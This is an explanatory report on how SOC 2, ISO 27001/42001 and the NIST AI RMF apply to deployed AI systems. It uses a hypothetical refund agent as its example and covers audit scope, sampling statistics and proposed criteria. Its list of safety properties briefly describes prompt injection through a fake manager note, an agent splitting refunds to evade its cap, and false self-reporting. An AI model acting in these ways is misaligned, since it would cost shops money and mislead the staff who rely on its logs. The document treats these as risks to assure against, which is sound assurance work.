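# SOC 2, ISO 27001 and NIST AI RMF compliance reporting for deployed AI systems

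## What is being assured, by whom, and on what evidence

Companies use SOC 2, ISO 27001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) to show outsiders how they manage the risks of their technology. SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) comes from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, and leads to an accountant's report on how a company runs and protects a system. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a company that meets it can obtain a certificate. The AI RMF is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. A newer standard, ISO 42001, does for AI roughly what ISO 27001 does for information security.

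SOC 2 and ISO 27001 predate the current generation of AI products, but companies now apply them to deployed AI systems, meaning models that customers are using, usually inside a larger product. Compliance reporting involves gathering records, having someone judge them, and giving the result to whoever asked for it.

### Why buyers ask

A business that buys software as a service hands over data, and sometimes authority, to a company whose offices and code it will probably never see. AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* page presents SOC reports as giving users the information they need to judge the risks of outsourcing. On its page about these reports, the University of Virginia's information security office explains SOC 2 to its staff as assurance about how a cloud vendor handles customer data. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports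 that demand keeps growing and that SOC 2 is now central to third-party risk management, the checks a company makes on its suppliers. One examination can serve hundreds of customers, so none of them has to send inspectors.

METR, a nonprofit that measures dangerous capabilities in AI models, both uses SOC 2 reports and is the subject of one. It rents servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and its managers review AWS's SOC 2 report once a year. It also holds secrets for its partners, including the performance and even the existence of unreleased models, so it commissioned a SOC 2 examination of its own. The resulting *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) is a useful example because METR published it, while most companies keep theirs private.

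Buyers of AI products have begun to ask for more than security. *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (Manimbo and Sigman, 2026) describes customers, regulators and investors who want proof of responsible AI, and reports faster sales for companies that can supply it. Manimbo and Sigman work for Schellman, which sells these audits, and they give no figures, but the commercial motive they describe is plausible.

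A hypothetical software firm sells online shops a customer-support agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can issue refunds. The agent is built on a language model that the firm buys from a model provider. Over a year, the firm makes 400 changes to the agent: it moves to new model versions, rewrites the prompts (the model's standing instructions) and alters the tools (the functions through which the agent acts). A shop considering the agent wants to know whether its customers' data will be safe and whether people could persuade the agent to give them money they aren't owed.

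The software firm here is the deployer, the company that uses a model in a product. The EU AI Act divides the roles a little differently. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) explains that under the Act, a firm that builds a general-purpose model into its own application is a "downstream provider", and a shop that uses the application in its business is a deployer.

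### The auditor's vocabulary

A control is a rule, procedure or technical measure meant to reduce a risk. METR's controls are typical. They require someone other than the author to approve each change, managers to review access rights every quarter, and critical security patches to be installed within three days. For the refund agent, an obvious control would be a cap on how much it can pay out without human approval.

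Criteria are the written benchmarks against which an auditor judges a company. The word has this meaning in both the American definitions reproduced in CAMICO's *Definitions of terms relevant to attestation engagements* and the international assurance standard ISAE 3000, as quoted by ICAEW, a British accountancy body. SOC 2 criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A company chooses which categories its auditor will apply. METR chose only security, while ContractPodAI (2025), which sells AI-based contract management, chose security, availability and confidentiality. Neither asked for an opinion on processing integrity, which covers whether a system processes information completely and accurately.

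Evidence is whatever the auditor collects to compare the company with the criteria, such as approval records, access logs, policies and interviews. American attestation standards require it to be "sufficient" and "appropriate", which roughly means that there is enough of it and that it is relevant to the question.

Scope is the set of products, sites, systems and dates that a report or certificate covers. METR's report covers the production platform where it runs evaluations, but excludes developers' sandboxes, non-production accounts and AWS. The auditor, a Florida firm called Insight Assurance, made its opinion conditional on AWS applying certain controls that the auditor had not examined. The refund firm could treat its model provider in the same way, so its report might cover the agent's servers, code and staff but not the model that decides who gets a refund.

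The auditor claims reasonable assurance, which the Center for Audit Quality, a group that represents American audit firms, describes as a high but not absolute level of confidence (CAQ, 2022). This level has no set percentage. In METR's report, the auditor gives some reasons for not claiming certainty: people make mistakes or get around controls, and controls that suit today's conditions may not suit next year's.

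A SOC 2 opinion uses "reasonable assurance" at two levels. The controls are meant to give reasonable assurance that the company will meet its "service commitments and system requirements", judged by the chosen criteria, and the auditor obtains reasonable assurance that they do. The company largely sets those commitments itself. METR's include encryption, vulnerability scans and procedures for handling breaches. If the refund firm has never promised a maximum rate of wrong refunds, an auditor has little reason to look for one.

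### An opinion, a certificate and a self-assessment

People in the trade often say that a company is "certified" for all of these frameworks. In fact they lead to different things.

In a SOC 2 examination, a company's managers describe their system and assert in writing that its controls meet the criteria. A licensed accountant then gives a formal opinion, called an attestation, on whether the controls meet them. A Type 1 report, such as METR's, covers whether the controls were well designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked throughout a period. The data-governance company OneTrust (2025), for instance, obtained a Type 2 report for the year from October 2024 to September 2025. A Type 2 report includes the auditor's tests and their results, according to *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), and its use is limited to people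 who know enough about the system to interpret it.

ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 lead to certification. Auditors examine a management system, which means the policies, roles, risk assessments, reviews and corrections by which an organisation runs an activity. IEC (2023), which publishes ISO 42001 jointly with ISO, describes it as a standard for organisations that provide or use AI-based products and services. Outside certification bodies issue the certificates, not ISO. These bodies can seek accreditation, an independent check on their competence, but ISO does not require it, so a buyer has some reason to check who issued a certificate. A company typically puts the standard into practice and audits itself before the outside audit. The certification body ISOQAR explains that regular surveillance audits follow.

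Manimbo and Sigman note that the scope of an ISO 42001 certificate specifies particular AI systems and the company's role in relation to them. A shop would learn nothing about the refund agent from a certificate that covers only the refund firm's internal hiring tool.

The AI RMF leads to neither an opinion nor a certificate. NIST describes it as guidance for voluntary use by organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It groups the work under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that the actions under them "do not constitute a checklist". A company that reports on the framework is therefore assessing itself, though it may pay a consultant to help. Modulos, a vendor of compliance software, points out that NIST certifies no one against the framework, and that the "NIST AI RMF certification" some consultants advertise is private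 training. NIST is now revising this first version of the framework.

| | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 | NIST AI RMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Independent licensed accountant | Outside certification body | The company itself |
| Object judged | Controls over a described system | A management system within a stated scope | The company's own handling of AI risk |
| Period covered | One date (Type 1) or a period such as a year (Type 2) | The certificate's term, with surveillance audits | Whatever the company chooses |
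| Who sees the result | Customers, likely customers, partners and regulators who understand the system | Anyone to whom the company shows the certificate | Anyone to whom the company shows its assessment |
| What failure looks like | An opinion with stated exceptions, an adverse opinion, or failed tests in a Type 2 report | No certificate, or the later loss of one | A gap that the company records against itself |

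The last row matters a good deal to a buyer. The refund firm's SOC 2 report can give a shop an outside auditor's account of a control that did not work, while the firm's AI RMF assessment includes failures only if the firm looked for them and decided to write them down.

### Following a procedure and behaving well

Suppose the refund firm rewrites the agent's prompt. An engineer drafts the new text, a colleague approves it, and the version-control system stores both names and the time. An auditor who selects that change can confirm that a second person approved it, which is evidence that the firm followed its procedure but doesn't show what the new prompt did to the agent. To find out whether the agent now pays refunds that it should refuse, somebody has to run it on many cases and count how many it wrongly pays.

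Procedural evidence is worth having, because without an approval rule one careless or dishonest engineer could remove the refund cap unnoticed. But treating a reviewed change as a safe one assumes that reviewers catch most of the bad changes. This seems fairly reasonable for conventional code, because a reviewer can read the code and work out much of what it will do. A reviewer can work out much less from a reworded prompt or the name of a new model version.

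Much of the evidence SOC 2 auditors see from AI companies is about procedures. *How SaaS and AI Companies Benefit from SOC 2 Examinations*, published by AAFCPAs, an accounting firm that sells these examinations, cites as examples documentation of how a company monitors model outputs, approves model changes, restricts access to training data and oversees third-party tools. Output monitoring is the closest of these to evidence of how a model behaves, but an auditor can confirm that the monitoring happened without judging whether the outputs were good.

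METR's report illustrates the difference. METR measures how AI models behave, but the opinion covers the security of the platform it uses to do so, not the accuracy of its measurements.

ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that something meets specified requirements. It treats testing, which determines an object's characteristics, as a separate activity. Some AI rules call for testing. Kyrychenko and colleagues report that signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models evaluate what a model can do and tends to do, using methods such as benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). According to Manimbo and Sigman, AIUC-1, a recent standard for AI agents, combines governance requirements with technical tests.

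A single control can also produce both kinds of evidence. If the refund firm requires the agent to pass a set of refund cases before any change goes live, the records will show both that the test ran and how the agent scored. How much a buyer learns from those records depends on which cases are in the set.

SOC 2 may move partly in this direction. In October 2026 the AICPA opened a consultation on revised criteria, with new points of focus on AI topics including model monitoring and prompt manipulation (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Points of focus help an auditor judge whether a company meets a criterion; they are not separate requirements. If approved, the new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. Auditors would still be assessing a company's controls, but the additions would help them judge whether those controls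 respond to these AI risks.

### Six safety properties

A safety property is a fact about how an AI system behaves or what it can do. "The firm has a policy on refund limits" describes the firm. "The agent exceeded its refund limit in 3 of 10,000 trials" states a safety property, and one that somebody else could check by repeating the trials. The shop that is considering the refund agent has reason to care about six of them:

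1. **Resistance to planted instructions.** Attackers can hide commands in the material that an agent reads, a technique known as prompt injection. A customer might paste into a complaint a line, dressed up as a note from the shop's manager, that orders a full refund. The property is how often the agent obeys.
2. **Staying within granted authority.** This concerns what the agent does with its powers when nobody is attacking it, such as whether it splits one large refund into several small ones to get under the cap.
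3. **Honest reporting of its own actions.** The agent tells the customer, and writes in its log, what it has done. The shop needs to know how often those accounts are false, because its staff will rely on them when something goes wrong.
4. **Dangerous capabilities.** These are things that the system could do if someone directed it to, such as breaking into other computers. They come mostly from the underlying model, so the provider is usually better placed to test for them than the refund firm is.
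5. **Reliability of outputs.** The agent should apply the shop's refund policy correctly, and should treat two customers with the same complaint alike.
6. **Stability when the model version changes.** A new version may score better on average and still do worse on any of the other five properties. The question is how far earlier test results still hold after the switch.

NIST's framework has its own list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI, which includes validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability, privacy, and fairness. Both lists include reliability, and resisting planted instructions is part of being secure. But NIST's terms are much broader, so a company can discuss at length how it pursues "secure and resilient" AI without counting how many planted instructions its agent obeyed.

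Stability is the hardest property to assure with a dated document, because the system can change after that date. METR's auditor gave its opinion on the platform as of 1 August 2025 and signed it 137 days later, on 16 December. By then METR had moved its main work from an older evaluation system to a newer one, which its managers disclosed in the report. At 400 changes a year, the refund firm would have changed its agent about 150 times in that period.

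## SOC 2: an accountant's opinion on controls over a period

A SOC 2 examination begins with a description the company writes of itself, and the finished report contains both that description and the auditor's account. The refund firm would go through the same steps as any other software company, so most of the AI-specific content depends on what the firm puts in its description.

### The company's description and assertion

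Managers first describe the system. METR's description covers infrastructure, software, people, data, procedures and METR's security commitments. In a separate assertion, METR's managers state that the description is accurate and that the controls are suitably designed. The refund firm would describe its servers, its code, the staff who work on the agent, the order data, the language model it calls and the steps for changing a prompt.

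It would also set out its commitments to customers. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) defines these as management's declarations to customers about how a system performs, usually made in contracts, service level agreements or public statements such as privacy notices. Many of the criteria end with "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, those objectives are the commitments and what the system must do to fulfil them.

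The wording of a sales contract can therefore affect the audit. If the refund firm promises shops that its agent will never pay out more than $200 without human approval, the auditor has a reason to test that cap.

*AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022), by the accounting firm EY, explains that the AICPA now emphasises describing the main commitments in enough detail, and that pointing readers to a description published elsewhere is often insufficient. EY also encourages companies to consider whether the frameworks they have adopted, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, count as commitments. By the same logic, a refund firm that tells customers it follows the AI RMF may need to describe that in its SOC 2 report.

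### Five categories and nine groups of common criteria

SOC 2 has five categories. The security category uses only the "common criteria", which come in nine groups, CC1 to CC9. Each of the other four uses the common criteria and adds some of its own. Once a company has chosen a category, the auditor usually applies all of its criteria, though a few may be irrelevant to a particular service.

The current text has 61 criteria, which Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* lists with short plain titles. Of these, 33 are common criteria, and 17 of the 33 come from a general framework for running any organisation, published by a US body called COSO (the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission). They make up the first five groups:

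- CC1 covers integrity, board oversight, lines of authority and competent staff.
- CC2 covers communication inside and outside the company.
- CC3 covers risk assessment.
- CC4 covers checks on whether the controls are working.
- CC5 covers the choice of controls and the policies behind them.

The AICPA wrote the remaining 16 criteria for examinations of this kind. CC6 covers access to systems and data, CC7 covers day-to-day operation and security incidents, CC8 covers changes, and CC9 covers business disruption and vendors.

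More than half of the criteria in a security examination would apply just as well to a hospital or a bank. Under CC1, for example, METR lists background checks, a code of conduct and yearly performance evaluations. Companies also use one control for several criteria. METR's yearly self-assessment of its controls appears under at least five, so a buyer can't count each satisfied criterion as a separate safeguard.

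AI-specific risks mostly enter through CC3. METR keeps a risk register, scores each risk by likelihood and impact, and creates tasks for those that score high on both. If the refund firm's register includes planted instructions, the auditor can ask which controls reduce that risk and then test them. If the register leaves them out, a good auditor might notice, but this depends on how well the auditor understands AI agents. KPMG, another large accounting firm, lists the audit team's competence among the issues AI raises for SOC reports.

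Processing integrity is the category closest to whether the agent behaves well. The AICPA defines it as processing that is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, and adds that it concerns whether a system achieves its purpose. For a refund agent, that would seem to include paying the refunds it should pay and refusing the rest. Availability covers only whether people can reach and use the system, so an agent that is online all year could pass even if it gets every refund wrong.

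Companies have some reason to leave out processing integrity, because it adds five criteria and invites questions about accuracy. OneMeta, an AI company that has published its report, chose only security, as METR did.

### Testing design, then operation

The auditor first assesses whether a control is designed to meet the criterion if people carry it out as described. A rule that a second engineer must approve each prompt change is well designed if the second engineer knows enough to judge the change and the first can't bypass the rule. A Type 1 examination ends after this step. METR's auditor made its opinion conditional on the controls having "operated effectively", which it had not tested.

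A Type 2 examination also covers how the controls operated, which auditors generally test by asking staff, watching them work, inspecting records, or repeating the control themselves to see if they get the same result. Asking staff is the weakest of these methods, so auditors usually combine it with another.

The period can be short. OneMeta's report covers the three months from August to October 2024. At 400 changes a year, the refund firm would make about 100 in that time. An auditor could easily miss a control that lapses every December, when the shops are busy.

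If ordinary code outside the model enforces the $200 refund cap, the auditor can attempt a payment of $201, see the code reject it, and reasonably expect the same result next time. If the cap is only a sentence in the prompt, a rejected attempt is much weaker evidence, because the agent might allow the refund if the request is worded differently or the customer is more persistent. The firm could describe both arrangements in its report as "refunds above $200 require human approval", so a reader would need the description of the test to tell them apart.

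### Exceptions and the four opinions

When a control fails a test, the auditor records an exception. In a Type 2 report, the auditor might write that they inspected 25 changes and found no record of approval for two. Managers often add a response, for example that an engineer made both changes during an outage and a colleague reviewed them the next morning. The auditor's opinion normally doesn't cover this response.

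An exception doesn't automatically spoil the opinion. The auditor considers whether the company's other controls still satisfy the criterion. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* puts the test as whether the controls "materially" meet the criteria. There are four possible results:

- An unqualified opinion means that the auditor found the description fair and the controls adequate in all material respects. METR received one.
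- A qualified opinion means the same except for a stated problem, such as one criterion that the company did not meet.
- An adverse opinion means that the problems are serious and widespread enough for the auditor to reject the company's assertion.
- A disclaimer means that the auditor could not get enough evidence to form an opinion.

A report with an unqualified opinion can therefore contain several exceptions. The shop should read the test results as well as the opinion, especially the results for access and changes, since a missing approval for a prompt change matters more to it than a late performance evaluation. A SOC 3 report, which companies often post on their websites, contains an opinion but no detailed test results, so it isn't much use for checking exceptions.

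### Carving out the model provider

The refund firm depends on a model that it neither built nor runs. Auditors call such a supplier a subservice organisation if the company needs the supplier's controls, together with its own, to keep its commitments. Management can choose between two standard methods of handling these suppliers in SOC 2, according to a comparison of SOC examinations posted by the US Department of Labor (2022).

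Under the inclusive method, the description covers the supplier's relevant controls and the auditor examines them too. Under the carve-out method, the description names the supplier and the kinds of control it is assumed to have, but the auditor doesn't examine those controls. Most deployers can expect to use the carve-out method, because the inclusive method requires the supplier's cooperation, and a large model provider with thousands of business customers probably won't let each customer's auditor examine its controls.

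METR's report, for example, carves out AWS and assumes that AWS guards its data centres and destroys old equipment properly. It leaves one of the common criteria, on physical access, entirely to AWS. METR's auditor notes that the description doesn't disclose AWS's actual controls.

In the same report, METR treats OpenAI even more lightly, listing it as an "AI tool" in a table of software that also includes Slack. It doesn't treat OpenAI as a subservice organisation or state any assumptions about OpenAI's controls. That may be reasonable for METR, whose report is about the security of its evaluation platform. It would be much harder to justify for the refund firm, particularly if the firm had chosen processing integrity, because the model decides who gets paid.

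After a carve-out, somebody still has to check the supplier, as METR's managers do in their yearly review of AWS's report. The refund firm could do the same with its model provider, and should look at the following:

- **The product covered.** The refund firm reaches the model through the provider's programming interface. A report on the provider's consumer chatbot may cover different systems.
- **The dates.** If the provider's report ends in March and the refund firm's ends in December, nobody has examined the provider's controls for the last nine months. Providers often fill such gaps with a letter from management stating that nothing important has changed, which is not an audit.
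- **The categories and exceptions.** A provider that chose only security has no opinion on whether its processing is accurate.
- **The provider's own carve-outs.** The provider may rent its servers from a cloud company and leave that company out in turn.
- **The provider's assumptions about its customers.** These are known as complementary user entity controls. A provider might assume, for instance, that customers keep their access keys secret and turn on certain logging settings. If the refund firm has done neither, the provider's good opinion doesn't protect it.

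The last point also applies to the shop. METR told readers of its report that they needed no such controls, but the refund firm might well assume that each shop sets its own refund limit and removes former employees from the dashboard. If a shop never reads this part of the firm's report, these controls could be missing while each company believes the other is handling them.

The shop may also struggle to get the provider's report, because SOC 2 reports have restricted readership and the shop is the refund firm's customer, not the provider's. It can at least ask the refund firm who reviewed the provider's report, when, and what they found. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends in its auditing guidelines for AI application providers that auditors obtain assurance reports such as SOC 2 and check whether AI-specific risks were in scope.

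Even when everyone has done this properly, both reports could be clean without covering what the shop cares about. The provider's auditor may have tested who can reach the servers that run the model, and the refund firm's auditor may have tested who can edit the prompt. Neither auditor had to test how the model and the prompt together respond to a planted instruction.

### What the auditor asks for

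Each criterion states a result, and the company chooses the controls to achieve it. The points of focus listed under the criteria are optional. According to the AICPA's text, using the criteria "does not require an assessment of whether each point of focus is addressed".

The points of focus changed in 2022, but the criteria did not (EY; Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*). Some audit firms present the changes as obligations. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* says they introduce "new control requirements" and tells organisations that they must create network diagrams and a hardware inventory. Both are sensible to have, and the firm's clients will probably have to produce them, but the obligation comes more from the auditor's approach than from the AICPA's text. Baker Tilly is less strict, saying that not every point of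 focus needs a control.

The distinction matters more for AI systems because auditors are fitting new kinds of evidence to criteria written for conventional software. The table separates requests with a clear basis in the criteria or their points of focus from those that depend largely on the audit firm or on what the company has promised.

| Area | Requests with a basis in the criteria | Requests that depend on the audit firm or the company's promises |
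|---|---|---|
| Access (CC6) | Who can edit the prompt and use the provider's access key; proof that people who left have lost access; the permissions of the agent's own account | A separate list of everyone who can view training data or past conversations |
| Change management (CC8) | For selected changes, proof of authorisation, testing and approval; a record of the approved configuration | A full history linking each answer to a model version, prompt and set of tools |
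| Monitoring (CC7) | Alerts for unusual activity, and records of what staff did about them | Alerts for drift, a gradual change in the agent's inputs or behaviour |
| Vendor risk (CC9) | A periodic assessment of the model provider | The provider's own SOC 2 report as the evidence |
| Processing integrity (PI1) | Records of inputs, processing and outputs; correction of errors | Accuracy tests of the model on a fixed set of cases |

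The request for version approvals has the strongest basis. Criterion CC8.1 requires a company to authorise, test, approve and document changes to "infrastructure, data, software, and procedures". This clearly covers a new prompt or model version, and the auditor can ask for the names of the engineer and approver, the test result and the date. The criterion doesn't specify the kind of test, so trying three friendly questions and running 2,000 refund cases with planted instructions in half of them both count as testing.

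Changes made by the model provider can be harder to track. Some providers let customers stay on a fixed version for a while, but some model names point to whichever version is newest. If the refund firm uses a name that points to the newest version, the model could change without a ticket, an approval or an entry in the firm's version-control system, and an auditor who selects changes from that system would not see it. The firm can close this gap by staying on a fixed version and treating each upgrade as a separate change.

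Lineage, a record of where a model or configuration came from, is a more mixed case. The points of focus under CC8.1 include keeping a baseline configuration, so an auditor can reasonably ask which prompt, model version and tools were live on 3 June. If a company trains its own models, the auditor may also want to trace the training data. Linford & Co, an audit firm, suggests asking how a company controls the development, testing and maintenance of the code behind its AI models, and whether anyone checks that the models' learning stays in line with the original objective. The first question concerns ordinary change management. The second is a good question but goes further than CC8.1.

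Inference logs record a model's inputs and outputs. Under processing integrity, the points of focus include complete and accurate records of inputs, processing and outputs, which closely describes these logs. If the report covers only security, the points of focus are about logging unusual activity, so the firm might keep security logs and discard the conversations. A shop that wants to reconstruct a disputed refund therefore has reason to ask which category the firm chose, and also how long it keeps the logs, since customers' messages are personal data that the firm may want to delete soon.

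The case for requesting drift alerts depends on what the firm has promised. Criterion CC7.2 covers monitoring for anomalies that indicate malicious acts, natural disasters or errors that affect the company's objectives. If the firm has promised accurate refunds, a slow rise in wrong ones is such an error, and the auditor can ask how the firm would notice it. If the firm has promised only to keep data safe, drift alerts are only weakly related to the criterion.

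CC9.2 requires a company to assess and manage the risks from its vendors. Companies usually do this by reading the provider's SOC 2 report, but a company could also send a questionnaire, run its own tests on the model, or do all three. The company would learn the most about the agent from the tests, but an auditor could accept a file containing only the report.

According to EY, the 2022 points of focus extend the consideration of access controls to system and service accounts, which are accounts that software uses. Agents have made these controls more important. The refund agent acts through such an account, so an auditor who follows this point would ask whether the account can only issue refunds on existing orders, for example, or can also change a customer's bank details. Restricting the account limits the damage the agent can do if it misbehaves for any reason, and accountants know how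 to test this kind of control.

A company can also include more controls than its auditor would require. Baker Tilly advises companies to put AI-specific controls under each part of the SOC 2 criteria. AAFCPAs (2026) describes an engagement that mapped the criteria to a client's architecture, data workflows and AI models, which clarified where controls existed and where gaps remained. As a result, two refund firms could both have clean SOC 2 reports, even if one had 30 tested controls on its agent and the other had none beyond the usual approvals.

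### What 25 approvals out of 400 can establish

Suppose the auditor picks 25 of the refund firm's 400 changes at random and finds that a second person approved each one. The report would state that the auditor noted no exceptions. A reader can calculate how strong this evidence is.

Call the true share of unapproved changes *p*. The chance that a randomly chosen change has an approval is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all 25 have one is about (1 − *p*)²⁵. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

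(1 − *p*)²⁵ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 11%. This formula assumes independent picks, but the auditor would not pick the same change twice. Correcting for that hardly affects the answer. If 44 of the 400 changes lacked approval, the chance of drawing a clean sample would be 4.9%, and with 43 it would be 5.3%. So the test can't rule out 43 unapproved changes in the year, or nearly one a week.

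Less frequent failures are even easier to miss. If four of the 400 changes had no approval, a sample of 25 would miss all four about 77% of the time, even if one of them was the change that removed the refund cap. To be 95% confident that there were fewer than four, the auditor would have to inspect 211 changes, more than half of the total.

Auditors don't rely on the sample alone, so this picture of what they know is somewhat unfair. At METR, an approved change goes into operation automatically and leaves a permanent record in the version-control system. If the refund firm's system refuses any change without a second person's approval, the auditor can inspect that setting, try to get around it, and check the log to see whether anyone switched it off. These checks give good reason to think all 400 changes had approval, and the 25 records then serve as confirmation. The 11% figure applies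 to a firm where engineers ask for approval by habit and nothing stops a change if they forget.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor samples at random from a complete list. If staff choose 25 favorable examples for the auditor, or the list omits changes that the model provider made, the bound doesn't hold.

This arithmetic covers only change approvals, so all 400 changes could have an approval while the agent pays 1 in 5 refunds wrongly. Someone could run the same calculation on refunds. If a reviewer checked 300 randomly chosen refund decisions against the shop's policy and found none wrong, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 1%. That check would need a separate sample and a reviewer who knows the refund policy.

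### Controls around the AI and the answers it gives

*Can We Truly Audit AI?*, from LBMC, an accounting firm that does this work, states that outside auditors cannot provide reasonable assurance on a generative AI system's output, but can provide it on the controls around how an organisation develops, maintains and uses the system.

Linford & Co sound more confident. They say that controls such as risk assessment, model testing, change management and monitoring turn the "black box" into a verifiable record, so auditors and others can rely on the system without seeing inside it. This seems too optimistic as a general claim, because a verifiable record of testing is a reason to rely on the model only if the tests were hard enough and resembled customers' actual use.

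LBMC's statement may be too sweeping, however. Attestation standards require criteria that allow reasonably consistent measurement, and no such criteria exist for much of what generative AI produces. Two accountants could disagree about whether a summary is good, for example. But if the shop's policy allows returns within 30 days with a receipt, two people who read the same order history will nearly always agree on whether the agent should have paid the refund. Measuring outputs looks feasible for a narrow task like this, and the definition of processing integrity already includes accuracy.

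The AICPA's criteria for processing (PI1.3) and outputs (PI1.4) both begin "The entity implements policies and procedures", so a company meets them by having suitable procedures that work, such as a weekly review of 50 refunds in which staff correct the wrong ones. The auditor would examine whether the review happened and whether staff corrected the errors they found. The auditor's description of the test might include the error rate, but the opinion would not cover that rate.

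A deployer that wants to tell its customers more can commit to a numerical target. If the refund firm promised that no more than 1% of refunds would break a shop's policy, its controls would have to give reasonable assurance of meeting that limit, and the auditor would find it difficult to judge them without looking at measured errors. Such a promise would be a commercial risk for the firm, which may be why a customer would find it informative.

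### The drafts of October and November 2026

*AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group is taking comments on its October draft of revised criteria until 15 January 2027. Guides from before October 2026 that say the AICPA has proposed nothing on AI are therefore out of date, but auditors will keep using the 2017 criteria until new ones replace them.

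According to Umesh, the draft adds points of focus on seven AI topics: AI governance, model monitoring, the handling of training data, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from so that it later misbehaves), telling people when AI has produced an output, and the risks of automated decisions. Several of these apply directly to the refund agent, because prompt manipulation includes planted instructions and every refund is an automated financial decision.

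Listing prompt manipulation under a criterion would probably lead more auditors to ask about it. Today, an auditor who knows little about AI could examine the refund firm and never raise the topic. If it were listed, a firm with no control against it would have to explain why, which would be a real improvement on relying on the firm's own risk register. But if the AICPA keeps its present approach to points of focus, a company could still satisfy the criterion without addressing each one, and its control against manipulation could be anything from a filter it tests weekly to a paragraph in a policy.

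The draft would also merge overlapping criteria, drop some, and add requirements in areas that need more attention. According to KPMG, the new criteria would be designed specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3, whereas the current ones are also used to examine supply chains and whole companies' cybersecurity.

In November, the AICPA opened a second consultation, on the criteria for describing a system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). For AI products, this may matter as much as the first draft. Readers learn from the description whether the system includes a model, who supplies it and what the company has promised about it, and the auditor's work follows from those statements. The AICPA has also joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer a certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team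 on AI Assurance Certification*).

Companies could adopt the revised SOC 2 criteria early. If the refund firm instead waited for the proposed effective date at the end of 2027 and then had an examination covering all of 2028, a shop would first read a report under the new criteria in early 2029. By then, the firm would have changed the agent more than 800 times at its present pace.

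## ISO 27001 and ISO 42001: certification of a management system

Unlike a SOC 2 auditor, who starts from a company's description of one system, an ISO auditor starts from the management system the company uses to run itself.

If the refund firm wanted both ISO certificates, it would find the two standards very similar in outline, because ISO uses one template for all its management system standards, with the same clause numbers and much of the same wording. India's national edition of ISO 42001, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), reproduces the international text unchanged. It requires a company to determine whether climate change is relevant to its management of AI, and ISO 27001 has had the same requirement for information security since 2024. The standards differ mainly in the risks a company must consider and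 in the list of controls at the back.

### Clauses 4 to 10

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. For the refund firm, they would mean roughly the following:

- Clause 4 (context): the firm identifies the people and outside pressures that matter to it, such as shops, shoppers and regulators, and writes down the scope of its management system. Under ISO 42001, it also determines its role in relation to each AI system.
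- Clause 5 (leadership): top managers adopt a policy and assign responsibilities.
- Clause 6 (planning): the firm assesses its risks, decides what to do about them, and sets objectives.
- Clause 7 (support): the firm provides money and competent staff, and keeps its documents in order.
- Clause 8 (operation): the firm carries out its plans and keeps the results.
- Clause 9 (evaluation): the firm decides what to measure, audits itself, and puts the results in front of top managers.
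- Clause 10 (improvement): the firm corrects its failures and tries to stop them from recurring.

Clause 10 is probably the most useful clause for safety, though it only helps with failures that somebody notices. If a shop complains that the agent refunded the same order twice, the firm would have to do more than repay the shop. It would have to find out why it happened, look for similar cases, fix the cause if necessary, check later that the fix worked, and keep records of all this.

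Clause 8 requires the firm to repeat its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when someone proposes "significant changes", but the standard doesn't define "significant". The firm makes 400 changes a year to the refund agent, and it might count the dozen new model versions as significant and treat the prompt edits as routine. A prompt edit can alter the agent's behaviour as much as a new model can, but under that policy its effects could go unassessed until the next planned assessment.

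The same clause requires a company to review the consequences of unintended changes and to control the outside services it relies on. An auditor therefore has good grounds to ask how the company would detect an unannounced update to its provider's model.

### Risk treatment and the Statement of Applicability

Once a company has assessed its risks, it has to decide how to treat them. It might reduce a risk, avoid it by dropping a feature, share it with an insurer, or accept it. Under both standards, the company then works out which controls it needs and compares them with the reference controls in that standard's Annex A to check that it hasn't missed any. It can also add controls of its own.

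The result is the Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls that the company considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. The company then writes a treatment plan, and its managers approve both the plan and the remaining risk.

A company uses Annex A to check its own reasoning about controls, and it can leave some out. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, lists compliance with 38 controls among the requirements for certification, but the standard's text is less strict: "Not all the control objectives and controls listed in Table A.1 are required". Most companies probably include nearly all of them, because every exclusion needs a reason and can prompt a question from the auditor.

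The current edition of ISO 27001, from 2022, has 93 reference controls in four groups: 37 organisational, 8 on people, 14 physical and 34 technological. ISO 42001 has 38 controls in nine groups.

| ISO 42001 group | Controls | What they might involve for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Policies (A.2) | 3 | A written AI policy that managers review regularly |
| Internal organisation (A.3) | 2 | A named owner for the agent, and a way for staff to raise concerns about it |
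| Resources (A.4) | 5 | Records of the model, data, tools, computers and skilled people the agent depends on |
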